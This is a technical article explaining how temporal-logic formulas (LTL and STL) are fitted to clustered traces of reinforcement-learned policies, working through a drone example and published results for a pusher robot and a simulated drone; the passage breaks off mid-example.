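# Describing the strategies of reinforcement-learned control policies with temporal logic

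## Policies, strategies and temporal-logic formulas

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the program to increase that reward. The result is a policy, which is a rule that picks an action based on the current state. For example, a drone's policy might use its height, speed and battery charge to pick the next motor commands. Engineers also call a policy a controller when it operates a machine.

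The rule is now usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs whose constants, the weights, come from training. An engineer can print out every weight and still not find out when the drone will turn back, because the same thousands of weights together produce every command and no single one stands for "turn back when the battery is low". Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, list this opacity among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies, along with poor performance in unfamiliar settings. For Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, the practical problem is that users cannot easily tell what a policy has learned, which conditions change its behaviour, or whether it will cope with a new situation.

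A policy often does its task in more than one way. The rule stays the same, but starting conditions vary, and what works in one situation fails in another. Sequeira and colleagues built a combat task in the computer game StarCraft II with this in mind: if the way to the enemy's headquarters lies open, a direct attack can win, and if terrain blocks it, the player may first have to capture another building and gain aircraft there. An average over both kinds of game would describe neither. Each distinct way of doing the task is a strategy. Since nobody can point to a strategy in the weights, researchers represent it by a group of similar traces, a trace being the step-by-step record of one run. (Some authors write "trajectory", "word" or "demonstration" for the same thing.)

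One method of describing strategies has four steps:

1. Run the policy many times, from varied starting conditions, and keep the traces.
2. Translate every time step of every trace into predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the battery is low" or "the speed exceeds 0.2 m/s".
3. Divide the traces into groups by similarity, with no labels given in advance. This is clustering, and each group stands for one strategy.
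4. For each group, search for a short temporal-logic formula that is true of the traces in it and, where possible, false of the rest.

The result is a statement for each strategy, for instance that the ball keeps gaining speed until it is stopped.

None of these steps examines the network's internals. An internal explanation would follow an action back through the layers to the intermediate values and weights that produced it. A temporal-logic formula describes behaviour, and researchers fit it to what the policy has already done. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, treat the system as a black box. Sequeira and colleagues could run the same procedure on a trained network and on a player whose decision rules they had written by hand. However, two policies with identical traces get identical formulas even if their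 internals are entirely different, so the formula cannot show which computation produced the behaviour.

### From measurements to predicates

Everything that follows uses one invented example, in which a drone climbs to inspect a mast and then flies to a landing pad. A recorder logs the drone's state at six time steps. Three predicates describe each step: "high" (the drone is more than 10 metres up), "low" (the battery is at 30% or less) and "pad" (the drone is over the landing pad).

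| Step | Height (m) | Battery (%) | Predicates that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 50 | none |
| 1 | 8 | 44 | none |
| 2 | 12 | 38 | high |
| 3 | 14 | 33 | high |
| 4 | 9 | 28 | low |
| 5 | 2 | 24 | low, pad |

The translation loses information. Battery levels of 28% and 3% both count as low. Wind has no predicate here, so no formula can include it, however much it affected the flight. Whoever chooses the predicates therefore decides which terms the explanation can use before any algorithm runs.

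### Grouping the traces

To group traces, an algorithm needs a measure of how similar two traces are. Because runs differ in length, researchers may first turn each trace into a fixed-length list of numbers, for instance by counting the steps at which each predicate is true. Each trace then becomes a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and similar traces lie close together. Plain counts lose the order of events, as Sequeira and colleagues point out. For example, a drone that inspects the mast and then lands gets the same counts as one that lands first and then inspects the mast.

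*Clustering*, a documentation page for the software library scikit-learn, describes the k-means algorithm, which divides data into k groups, with k chosen by the user. The algorithm picks k starting centres, most simply k of the data points, and assigns every point to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until the centres hardly move. This reduces the sum of squared distances between points and centres, but the algorithm may stop at a division that is only locally the best. The result depends heavily on the starting centres, so users run the algorithm several times. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, proved that with enough noise and enough dimensions, almost every division of the data is a stopping point, and the algorithm returns the division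 it began with, even where other methods recover the true groups. Their theorem requires dimensions on the order of the cube of the number of data points, far more than the few hundred features one might have for a few thousand traces. The result is still a good reason to check that different starts agree.

Hierarchical clustering usually works from the bottom up, starting with each trace in its own group and repeatedly merging the two closest groups until one remains. The linkage criterion determines which groups count as closest. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest members of two groups, complete linkage the distance between the farthest, and average linkage the mean distance over all pairs. Ward's criterion merges the pair of groups that adds least to the spread within groups. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen height yields the final groups, as *Performance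 Benchmarking and Optimisation of Clustering Algorithms* (2026) describes. The user need not fix the number of groups beforehand. Sequeira and colleagues chose the cut with the highest Caliński–Harabasz score, which rises when groups lie far apart compared with the scatter inside them. The groups depend heavily on the choice of distance and linkage, according to *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014).

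Neither algorithm can detect that a policy has no distinct strategies. K-means set to produce four groups will divide almost any set of traces into four. People have to judge by other means whether the groups represent distinct strategies, and a short formula that fits one group and not the others is evidence that the group represents one.

### Linear temporal logic

Ordinary propositional logic joins statements with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time. If p and q are predicates, or formulas already built from predicates, then:

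- X p ("next p") is true at a step if p is true at the following step.
- F p ("eventually p", with F for "finally") is true if p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always p", with G for "globally") is true if p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("p until q") is true if q is true now or at some later step and p is true at every step before that.

The "until" of LTL is stricter than the everyday word, since "p U q" requires q to happen. If a drone climbs throughout the recording but never gets above 10 metres, "climbing U high" is false. F p is an abbreviation for "true U p", where "true" is the formula that always holds, and G p is an abbreviation for "not F not p".

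The standard definitions assume infinite sequences, but recorded runs are finite. *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses the version for finite traces. In this version, "always" covers only the steps up to the last recorded one, and any formula that begins with "next" is false at the last step because no step follows it. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first step.

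Three formulas show how this works on the drone's six steps.

The first formula, G(not low), means "the battery is never low". A single step with a low battery makes it false, and the battery is low at step 4.

The formula (not low) U high means that the battery does not run low before the drone gets high. "High" is first true at step 2, and the battery is not low at steps 0 and 1, so the formula is true. The battery level after that makes no difference.

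F(low and X pad) is best read from the inside out. "X pad" is true only at step 4, because the drone is over the pad only at step 5. "Low" is true at steps 4 and 5. Both are true at step 4, where the battery is low and the drone is over the pad one step later, so the formula is true. Step 5 does not satisfy "low and X pad" because no step follows it.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Maler and Nickovic introduced signal temporal logic (STL) in 2004, which applies these operators to measurements. Its predicates are inequalities with a numerical threshold, such as "battery > 30", and its temporal operators have a time window measured from the current moment. F[0,3](height > 10) means that the height exceeds 10 metres at some step from 0 to 3. G[0,3](battery > 30) means that the battery stays above 30% at every one of those steps. Both formulas are true of the drone's trace. G[0,5](battery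 > 30), whose window covers the whole trace, is the STL counterpart of G(not low) and is false of the trace.

"False" is a blunt verdict, though. A battery that dips to 29.9% for one step and a battery that dies in mid-air violate the formula alike. STL therefore comes with a second way of evaluating formulas, which returns a number, the robustness. It is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if the trace violates it, and its size shows by how much. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, give the rules for computing it:

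- For an inequality such as "battery > 30", take the measured value minus the threshold.
- For "not", reverse the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller of the two numbers, and for "or" the larger.
- For "always", take the smallest number in the window, and for "eventually" the largest.

For G[0,5](battery > 30) the drone's six margins are 20, 14, 8, 3, −2 and −6. "Always" takes the smallest, so the robustness is −6, meaning that the charge was 6 percentage points short at the worst moment. With the window [0,3] only the first four margins count, and the robustness is 3. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes robustness as approximately how far the signal can be shifted before the verdict changes. In this example, lowering every battery reading by a little more than 3 points makes the formula with the shorter window false. *Average-based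 Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem that positive robustness implies satisfaction and negative robustness implies violation.

The size of a robustness value is less reliable than its sign, as "until" shows. For p U q, each step in the window gets a score, which is the smaller of q's margin at that step and p's worst margin up to and including that step. The robustness is the largest score. For (battery > 30) U[0,5] (height > 10), only steps 2 and 3 can have positive scores. At step 2 the drone is 2 metres above the threshold and the worst battery margin so far is 8 points, so the score is 2. At step 3 the margins are 4 metres and 3 points, so the score is 3, which is also the robustness. But this calculation compares metres with percentage points. If the recorder had logged height in centimetres, step 2 would score 8, the smaller of 200 and 8,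 and the robustness of the same flight would be 8. So a robustness of 8 for one formula and 3 for another does not show that the trace satisfies the first more comfortably, unless the quantities share a scale.

(There is also a small difference of convention. The rule of Fushimi and colleagues requires p to hold at the step where q comes true, whereas in the definition of Raha and colleagues p may stop holding just then. On the drone's trace both lead to the verdict "true".)

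### Fitting a formula to a group

In the last step of the method, the traces are given and an algorithm has to find a formula for them, which reverses the order used so far. The algorithm usually takes positive traces, which should satisfy the formula, and negative traces, which should violate it. For a given strategy, the positive traces come from its own group, and the negative traces may come from the other groups. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) contrasts each of a pushing robot's four strategies with the other three.

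The learned formula depends on the choice of negative traces. Raha and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that empties waste bins. In the positive trace, it goes along a hallway, visits an office and later reaches a rubbish container. In the only negative trace, it reaches the container before the office. The formula F(office and F X container) tells the two apart. It means that the robot is at some point in the office and at some later point at the container. If two negative traces are added in which the order is right but the robot drives through a wet area, this formula wrongly accepts both, and the algorithm has to add "and G(not wet)". The robot in the positive trace had avoided the wet area all along, but the formula included this only after the new negative traces were added. A formula found in this way describes how a group differs from its negative traces, not everything its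 members have in common.

Roy and colleagues observe that, without negative traces, the formula "true" accepts every trace provided and is as short as possible, but gives no information about them. To rule it out, they require the algorithm to return a formula, up to a given length, that accepts all the positive traces, where no other formula within that length accepts them all and a strictly smaller set of traces overall.

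A formula can seldom separate real groups of traces perfectly, so an algorithm may have to allow some errors. The misclassification rate is the share of traces that a formula wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects. If a formula rejects 12 of 100 positive traces and accepts 8 of 100 negative ones, it misclassifies 20 of 200, a rate of 10%. The formula "true" accepts every trace, so its rate on the same traces would be 50%, and a rate of 40% would be very little better.

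A low rate is useful only if the formula is short. Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, measure a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas. Their example, (p U X q) or X q, has size 5 because its subformulas are p, q, X q, p U X q and the whole formula, with the repeated X q counted once. Of the drone's formulas, G(not low) has size 3, (not low) U high has size 4 and F(low and X pad) has size 5. Sizes from different authors are not always comparable. Raha and colleagues count every node of the syntax tree, including repetitions, so (p U X q) or X q has size 7 by their measure.

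Formula size matters because, without a limit on it, a formula can always separate the positive traces from the negative ones without error. Any positive trace and any negative trace first differ at some step, and a string of "next" operators can point to that step. Joining such statements for all pairs with "and" and "or" gives a formula that classifies every trace correctly. Gaglione and colleagues put its size on the order of the square of the number of traces times the length of the longest, or about 240,000 for 200 traces of six steps. Nobody would learn anything from reading such a formula, because it only copies the data into another notation.

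Two groups of traces are separable if some formula accepts every trace in one and rejects every trace in the other. Given the construction just described, such a formula exists unless the same sequence of predicate values appears in both groups. This can easily happen, because flights that differ by metres may become identical once predicates replace the measurements. In practice, the more interesting question is whether a formula short enough to read can separate the groups. If none is found, the cause may be the clustering, the predicates or a limit on computing time.

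### Origins of the method

Researchers were searching for short formulas before they applied the search to learned policies. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) wanted to help engineers understand complex software from examples of its execution, and they tested their algorithms on a protocol that a group of computers uses to elect a leader. Earlier methods had relied on templates, which are formulas with gaps to fill in, or had severely restricted the formulas. Neider and Gavran's first algorithm needs no template. It checks whether any formula of size 1 fits all the examples, then size 2, and so on. It translates each check into a large problem in propositional logic and solves it with a SAT solver, a program that specialises in such problems. The first formula it finds is therefore one of the smallest that fit the examples. Neider and Gavran sought small formulas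 because they believed, plausibly, that these are easier for people to understand.

Gaglione and colleagues later adapted the search to noisy data, so that it returns the smallest formula whose misclassification rate is below a limit set by the user. The main obstacle is still the amount of computation the search requires. Raha and colleagues report that finding the smallest formula is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case) even for very small fragments of LTL. In the fragment they study, which leaves out "until", the number of candidate formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each added unit of size.

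Interest in such descriptions of learned systems came in part from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme on 31 January 2019. The announcement, DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), gives the aim as systems that assess their own performance and report it in an easily understood form to the people who work with them. The programme's web page, DARPA's *CAML*, says that current learning systems "are unable to communicate their task strategies". The call for proposals, DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, asked for ways to summarise a system's behaviour into general patterns and suggested symbolic rules, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly" for a self-driving car.

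Four contractors shared about $20.9 million for a four-year programme, now complete. One was SRI International, the research institute where Sequeira and colleagues carried out the StarCraft II study. Temporal logic suited the agency's request well because a rule about a dirt road can be translated almost directly into a formula. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) applied the search to policies trained in the context of the programme for a pushing robot and a drone. The traces were already clustered into strategies, and they wanted formulas that expressed the rule behind each strategy.

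## The pusher robot and its four strategies

The pushing robot has an arm in two parts, an upper arm and a forearm, and it interacts with a ball and a wall. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* lists four strategies:

1. Tap the ball towards the wall.
2. Tap the ball, rotate around and stop it.
3. Tap the ball and stop it with the upper arm.
4. Bounce the ball off the wall.

The robot learned by model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the result of taking a given action in a given state and uses these predictions to plan. *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2020) describes one version for a game on an eight-by-eight grid, where an agent collects fuel on its way to a goal while an adversary chases it. At each step, the planner predicts where possible sequences of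 moves would lead, carries out only the first move of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, and then plans again. In such a system, the network predicts what will happen and the search chooses the action. The pusher papers cite a different model-based algorithm, devised for dexterous manipulation, and give no details of the training. But if the pusher also plans its moves, even a complete understanding of its network would not directly show when the arm will stop the ball, so its traces are the more obvious place to look.

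Each trace records seven features per time step. Two are yes-or-no, such as whether the ball is touching the robot, and five are continuous, such as the total movement of the upper arm.

It is unclear how the four groups of traces were formed. Gaglione and colleagues mention clustering in their overview but do not describe it, and none of the pusher papers names a clustering algorithm or similarity measure. Gaglione and colleagues also refer to "policies" in the plural, so the four strategies may not all come from a single policy.

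No published source establishes how the pusher's traces were grouped, and the method affects how much the formulas can show. Rebecca Russell, whose collaboration the interval paper acknowledges, had earlier worked with Acharya and colleagues on a grid game, where they labelled traces without any clustering. They listed milestones, such as reaching the goal or being captured by the adversary, and labelled every time step with the next milestone the agent would reach. The names of the pusher's strategies, such as tap, rotate and stop, look rather like milestones. If someone labelled the pusher's traces in this way, the groups reflect events that an expert chose, and a formula about contact with the ball would partly recover the expert's own rule. If an algorithm grouped the traces by overall similarity, a short formula that fits one group would be better evidence that the group represents a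 strategy.

### Finding a formula with a constraint solver

Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *MaxSAT-based temporal logic inference from noisy data*, applied to the pusher an STL version of the error-tolerant search that Gaglione and colleagues had published for LTL the year before. The user supplies positive traces, negative traces and an error threshold, which is the highest misclassification rate that the user will accept. The search then works as follows:

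1. Represent the unknown formula as a graph with n numbered nodes. Each node holds a predicate or an operator, and an operator points to the nodes it applies to, which have lower numbers. Node 1 is always a predicate, and node n stands for the whole formula.
2. Describe the graph with variables. For each node and each possible label, a true-or-false variable records whether the node has that label. Further variables record which nodes it points to. For STL there are also numerical variables for the thresholds and for the ends of the time windows.
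3. Add hard constraints, which every solution must obey. Some make sure that the variables describe a proper formula, for instance that no node has two labels. The others evaluate the formula on the traces. For every node, trace and time step, one variable records whether that part of the formula is true there, and the constraints link these variables according to the definitions of the operators. In LTL, for example, if node 2 is "next" applied to node 1, then node 2 is true at step 4 exactly when node 1 is true at step 5.
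4. Add one soft constraint per trace. Node n should be true at the first step of a positive trace and false at the first step of a negative one. The solver may break soft constraints, but each carries a weight, and the solver maximises the total weight of those it keeps. With 300 traces of equal weight, each counts for 1/300, and the total is 1 minus the misclassification rate.
5. Start with n = 1. If the best formula of that size misclassifies no more traces than the threshold permits, stop. Otherwise add a node and solve the new problem.

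The search returned the formula F[1,3)(s0 = 0) for one of the pusher's strategies. Node 1 is the predicate "s0 = 0", and node 2 is the operator F ("eventually"), which points to node 1. The round bracket excludes the right-hand end of the window, so [1,3) covers steps 1 and 2. The formula's size is its number of nodes, and a repeated subformula gets only one node.

When all the unknowns are true-or-false variables, the task is a MaxSAT ("maximum satisfiability") problem. Thresholds such as 0.003 are real numbers, so STL needs a MaxSMT solver, which also handles arithmetic. Gaglione and colleagues used Z3, a solver from Microsoft, for both. The computation required rises steeply as the formula grows. Each new node adds a variable for every step of every trace, so with 300 traces of ten steps it would add 3,000 variables. It also multiplies the number of ways to connect the nodes.

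### Why the search limits size and tolerates errors

With no limit on size, an STL formula can fit any labels, just as an LTL formula can. If a positive and a negative trace differ in some feature at some step, a small formula can separate them. For example, if the ball speed at step 3 is 0.4 m/s in the positive trace and 0.2 m/s in the negative one, F[3,4)(speed ≥ 0.3), whose threshold is halfway between the two speeds, accepts the first trace and rejects the second. With 150 traces of each kind, there are 22,500 such pairs and as many formulas. Joining the 150 formulas for each positive trace with "and", then joining the 150 results with "or", gives a formula with about 67,500 nodes. It makes no errors, because each positive trace satisfies its own conjunction and each negative trace violates at least one formula in every conjunction. The same construction would work equally well if the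 labels were random.

An error threshold keeps formulas short. Suppose a formula of size 4 describes a behaviour perfectly, but 5% of the traces have the wrong label. A formula that must fit every label, including the wrong ones, can grow far beyond size 4. With a threshold of 5%, the search never needs to go past size 4, because the original formula is already within the threshold.

Gaglione and colleagues tested this on 148 samples of 12 to 1,000 traces each, which they generated from twelve LTL formulas of kinds common in practice. They made a second set by flipping up to 5% of the labels in each sample. They limited each run to 900 seconds and compared the results with those of Neider and Gavran's exact search, which tolerates no errors.

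| Search | Timeouts, original labels | Timeouts, flipped labels | Average size, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 36 of 148 | 124 of 148 | 5.96 |
| Threshold 5% | 27 of 148 | 87 of 148 | 2.95 |
| Threshold 10% | 26 of 148 | 40 of 148 | 2.54 |

The threshold clearly helps, and a threshold of twice the noise level helps most, but a generous threshold saves time partly by accepting a cruder description. The last column shows an average size of 2.54, while nine of the twelve formulas behind the data have size 5 or more. This suggests that the search often stopped at a simpler formula than the one that had produced the traces.

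The noise in the artificial samples consisted of incorrect labels. When a formula fails on some of the pusher's traces, the labels may be correct and the strategy more varied than the formula allows.

### Eleven traces for thirty-eight minutes

For each of the pusher's four strategies, Gaglione and colleagues assembled a sample of 150 positive traces from that strategy and 150 negative traces from the other three. They give formulas for only one sample, the one for strategy 3. Their charts number the strategies from 0 to 3, so this may be the fourth strategy listed above, bouncing the ball off the wall.

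| Formula | Size | Misclassified traces (of 300) | Rate | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true (accepts everything) | 1 | 150 | 50% | – |
| Best formula of size 1 | 1 | 100 | 33.33% | not given |
| F[1,3)(s0 = 0) | 2 | 58 | 19.33% | 37 seconds |
| (s5 > 0.003) U[1,3) (s0 = 0) | 3 | 47 | 15.67% | 38 minutes |

The paper reports that any threshold from 19.33% up to, but not including, 33.33% leads to the formula of size 2. A formula of size 1 must therefore be good enough at a threshold of 33.33%, which gives the rate for size 1.

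Most of the improvement over "true" comes from the first two nodes. A single predicate corrects 50 of the 150 errors, and a second node corrects another 42. A third node corrects 11 more, but the solver ran about 60 times as long to find it, well past the 900-second limit on the other pusher runs. The three-node formula still gets nearly one trace in six wrong.

In the definition of "until" that Gaglione and colleagues use, the left-hand side has to hold only from the start of the window. The formula of size 3 is therefore true if s0 is 0 at step 1, or if s0 is 0 at step 2 and s5 was above 0.003 at step 1. The formula of size 2 is true if s0 is 0 at step 1 or at step 2. The third node thus adds only a condition on s5 at step 1, which matters when s0 is 0 at step 2 but not at step 1. Every trace that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies the shorter one, so the longer formula can improve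 on the shorter one only by rejecting negative traces that the shorter one wrongly accepted. The net gain of 11 must be the number of those traces minus the number of positive traces newly rejected.

The paper does not explain which features the variables in the formulas stand for. It calls the seven features u1 to u7, with u1 for contact between ball and robot, but the formulas contain s0 and s5. The s variables may be the same list numbered from zero, though this is a guess. F[1,3)(s0 = 0) would then mean that the ball is out of contact with the robot at step 1 or step 2, which would make sense if the robot has just tapped it. Although the formula has only two nodes, a reader cannot tell what the robot is doing without a key to the variables.

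Gaglione and colleagues also tried a faster method, which learns a decision tree. The algorithm finds a small formula that separates the traces moderately well, splits them into those that satisfy it and those that violate it, and repeats this on both groups. A user can require cleaner splits, which gives a tree with fewer nodes but takes longer. Under strict enough requirements, the algorithm timed out on all four pusher samples. Under looser ones, the trees classified every trace in all four samples correctly, while the search for a single formula with zero error timed out.

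The perfect score shows that a formula allowed to use all seven features can separate the groups, but not that the formula is short. On the artificial samples with flipped labels, trees built with the loosest setting were equivalent to formulas of average size 57. The score was also measured on the same traces the algorithm used to build the trees, and a large enough formula can always separate those perfectly, as the 67,500-node recipe shows.

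### Traces with uncertain values

The analyses above treat the recorded numbers as exact. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* instead replaces each trace with an interval trace, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each feature at every step. An interval trace represents the infinitely many traces that stay between these bounds. For the pusher, the intervals represent uncertainty about the policies and the environment. The paper does not explain how the interval widths were determined or state how many interval traces there were.

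A formula may be true of some traces within an interval and false of others, so the method uses robustness, which measures how strongly a trace satisfies or violates the formula, instead of a true-or-false result. For a positive interval trace, it takes the lowest robustness of any trace between the bounds. For a negative one, it takes the highest robustness and reverses the sign, so the number is negative if any trace between the bounds satisfies the formula. The smallest of these numbers over all the interval traces is the formula's worst-case margin. An OptSMT solver, which maximises a numerical quantity rather than the weight of soft constraints, searches for the formula with the largest worst-case margin. The search again starts at size 1 and ends when the margin reaches a value set by the user or the formula reaches a maximum size.

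*Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* illustrates this with one positive interval, from 4 to 9, one negative interval, from 1 to 6, and formulas of the form x > c. It gives c = 5 as the best choice. The worst-case margin is then −1, because the positive value could be as low as 4 and the negative value as high as 6, each on the wrong side of the threshold by 1. Lowering c to 4.5 would help the positive interval but hurt the negative one, for a margin of −1.5. In general, the best threshold is halfway between the lowest positive value and the highest negative value. If the intervals overlap, the margin is minus half the distance between those two values.

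Working with intervals is also faster. On ten artificial datasets with at most three interval traces per class, fitting a formula to the intervals took at most a hundredth of the time needed to draw 200 ordinary traces at random from each interval and fit a formula to those. This is presumably because the solver handled two numbers per step instead of 200.

For the pusher, the method used a single feature, the change in the ball's speed, written x below. A contact adds momentum to the ball when x is positive and absorbs momentum when x is negative.

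| Strategy | Formula | Worst-case margin (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tap towards the wall | (x > −0.232) U[2,4) (x > −0.232) | −0.848 |
| 2. Tap, rotate and stop | (x > 0.21) U[0,3) G[1,3)(x > 0.21) | −0.4 |
| 3. Tap and stop with the upper arm | G[1,4)(x > 0.266) | −0.35 |
| 4. Bounce off the wall | (x > 0.231) U[4,5) (x > 0.231) | −0.385 |

All four margins are negative, so for every strategy the formula misclassifies at least one trace that the intervals allow. Reversing the halfway rule shows how far the strategies overlap. For strategy 1, the lowest positive value is −0.232 − 0.848 = −1.08, and the highest negative value is −0.232 + 0.848 = 0.616. The ball could therefore lose more than 1 m/s at the decisive moment in a run of strategy 1 and gain about 0.6 m/s in a run of another strategy, and no threshold on x can classify both runs correctly.

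The same sum gives 0.61 or 0.616 for the other three strategies. Each row compares one strategy with the remaining three, so if only one strategy had runs that could reach this value, the figure in its own row would be lower. At least two strategies must therefore share this upper extreme of the ball's change in speed.

The strategies may still be distinguishable, because a worst-case margin depends only on the most extreme interval trace. One odd run or one very wide interval can make it negative even if all the other traces lie well apart. A longer formula or one with more features might have done better. Information about contact with the upper arm, for instance, ought to help with a strategy of stopping the ball with it. The decision trees, which had all seven features and ordinary traces, did separate the groups. Without a misclassification rate for the four formulas, nobody can tell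 whether they sort most of the pusher's runs correctly or hardly any.

### What the four formulas mean

Three of the four formulas contain an "until", which suggests a sequence of events: one thing goes on until another happens. But in the formulas for strategies 1 and 4, the same statement stands on both sides. The definition in *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* shows what is left of the "until" in that case. Evaluated at the start of a trace, A U[a,b) B is true if there is a step j in the window from a up to, but not including, b such that:

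- B is true at step j, and
- A is true at every step from a up to, but not including, j.

For strategy 1, A and B are both "x > −0.232", and the window [2,4) contains steps 2 and 3. Suppose first that j is 2. Then A must be true at step 2. The second condition is empty, because the window has no steps before step 2. Now suppose that j is 3. Then A must be true at step 3 and also at step 2. Either way A is true at step 2, and A at step 2 is enough on its own. So the whole formula reduces to "A is true at step 2". (Under the more usual definition, in which the left-hand side must hold from the current moment onwards, it would reduce to A at steps 0, 1 and 2.)

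The formula for strategy 1 thus means that, at step 2, the ball does not lose 0.232 m/s or more. The paper explains it as a "transition from losing momentum to gaining momentum", but the formula requires the same thing before and after, so it cannot express a change, and a ball that lies still throughout the recording satisfies it.

The formula for strategy 4 reduces in the same way. Its window contains only step 4, so the formula means that the ball gains more than 0.231 m/s at that step. The paper's explanation keeps the "until" and adds that the ball is gaining momentum. That is correct for step 4, but the formula puts no condition on earlier steps.

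The formula for strategy 3 uses G, "always", and requires a gain of more than 0.266 m/s at each of steps 1, 2 and 3. However, the paper's explanation begins "Some time from time-step 1 to time-step 4", which is how one would read F, "eventually". The word "always" appears later, where the change is compared with the threshold, so a reader has to guess which operator applies. A single strong tap at step 2 would be enough for F but not for G.

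Strategy 2 is the only one whose "until" does any work, and what it does is odd. According to the paper, the ball gains momentum from step 0 to step 3. Written out, the formula is true if x exceeds 0.21 at one of these sets of steps:

- steps 1 and 2,
- steps 0, 2 and 3, or
- steps 0, 1, 3 and 4.

So the ball may lose speed at step 0 if it gains enough at steps 1 and 2. It may also lose speed at step 1 or step 2 if it gains enough around that step. Nothing in the formula corresponds to rotating around the ball or stopping it.

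Any trace that satisfies the formula for strategy 3 also satisfies the formulas for strategies 1 and 2. Such a trace has gains above 0.266 m/s at steps 1, 2 and 3. It therefore has gains above 0.21 m/s at steps 1 and 2, which satisfies the formula for strategy 2, and a change above −0.232 m/s at step 2, which satisfies the formula for strategy 1. The formulas therefore don't separate strategy 3 from strategies 1 and 2, whatever the data look like.

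The redundant "until" results from how the algorithm counts a formula's size. The formula F[2,3)(x > −0.232), "eventually, within a window that contains only step 2", has the same meaning and would have been much easier to read. It has two distinct subformulas, the predicate and the whole formula. The published formula also has two, because the predicate on both sides of the "until" counts once. The two formulas therefore have the same size, and they also have the same margin. The paper notes that when several formulas of a given size are equally good, the algorithm returns one of them. Raha and colleagues count repetitions, which would give the "until" formula size 3 and the simpler one size 2, so a search that prefers smaller formulas would have avoided the redundancy. Readability evidently matters to specialists too, since the misleading explanations come from people who design algorithms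 for temporal logic.

### Faster searches since 2022

The pusher results date from 2021 and 2022, and their running times are now out of date. In 2025, Gabriel Bathie, Nathanaël Fijalkow and three co-authors presented Bolt, a program that learns LTL formulas from finite traces. Bolt was over 100 times faster than the best earlier programs on more than 70% of their benchmark problems, and its formulas were the same size or smaller in 98% of cases. It builds many small formulas, then searches for a compact way to combine them with "and" and "or".

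A 100-fold speed-up would cut 38 minutes to 23 seconds. But Bolt learns LTL, so someone would first have to turn the pusher's measurements into predicates with fixed thresholds, which the STL search set automatically. If each added node multiplied the running time by 60, as the step from size 2 to size 3 roughly did, the faster search would reach only about one node further in the same time.

More recent work on robots aims to find better formulas as well as find them faster. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) argue that explanations from existing methods are typically verbose, inconsistent and too loose to give much insight. They simplify theirs by filtering out predicates. The pusher's formulas are not verbose, but the one for tapping a ball towards a wall could fairly be called too loose,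 because it is also true of a ball nobody has touched.

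## The simulated drone and its three groups

For the pusher, the search contrasted each strategy with the other three. The same researchers dropped this contrast for the CAML programme's other machine, a simulated drone. In work published in 2022, Roy and colleagues divided 10,000 traces of its flights into three groups with k-means, then searched for formulas that fit each group, without using traces from the other groups. Later that year, Gaglione and colleagues added in a short overview that the three groups had turned out not to be separable and that the formulas described the whole dataset.

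The predicates record whether the battery is low, whether the drone is gliding (flying without thrust), yawing (swinging its nose left or right) or rolling (tilting to one side), and whether it has reached its target. Roy's doctoral thesis, *Learning Temporal Properties for Explainability and Verification* (2024), retells the experiment with two more formulas. Neither account gives the drone's task, the length of its flights, the sizes of the three groups or the quantities that k-means compared.

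### Why "true" always fits

Roy and colleagues learn from positive traces only, because negative traces are often hard to get. Nobody wants to record a medical device injuring a patient or a car hitting a pedestrian, and a black box produces traces only of what it actually does. These reasons apply less well to the drone, because the other two groups could have supplied negative traces.

Without negative traces, the problem is ill-posed, meaning the data do not determine an answer. The formula "true" fits every recorded flight, and so does a huge formula that lists every recorded flight and accepts nothing else.

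Roy and colleagues' repair combines a size limit n with the requirement that no other fitting formula within the limit accepts a strictly smaller set of traces. Avellaneda and Petrenko proposed this combination in 2018 for finite automata, which are simple machines that read a trace step by step and accept or reject it. Roy and colleagues call the requirement language minimality, because a formula's language is the set of all traces it accepts, recorded or not. This requirement rules out "true" whenever a stricter formula fits, and the size limit rules out the list.

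An invented example with two flights shows what the definition leaves open.

| Flight | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | glide | glide | low |
| B | low | glide | low |

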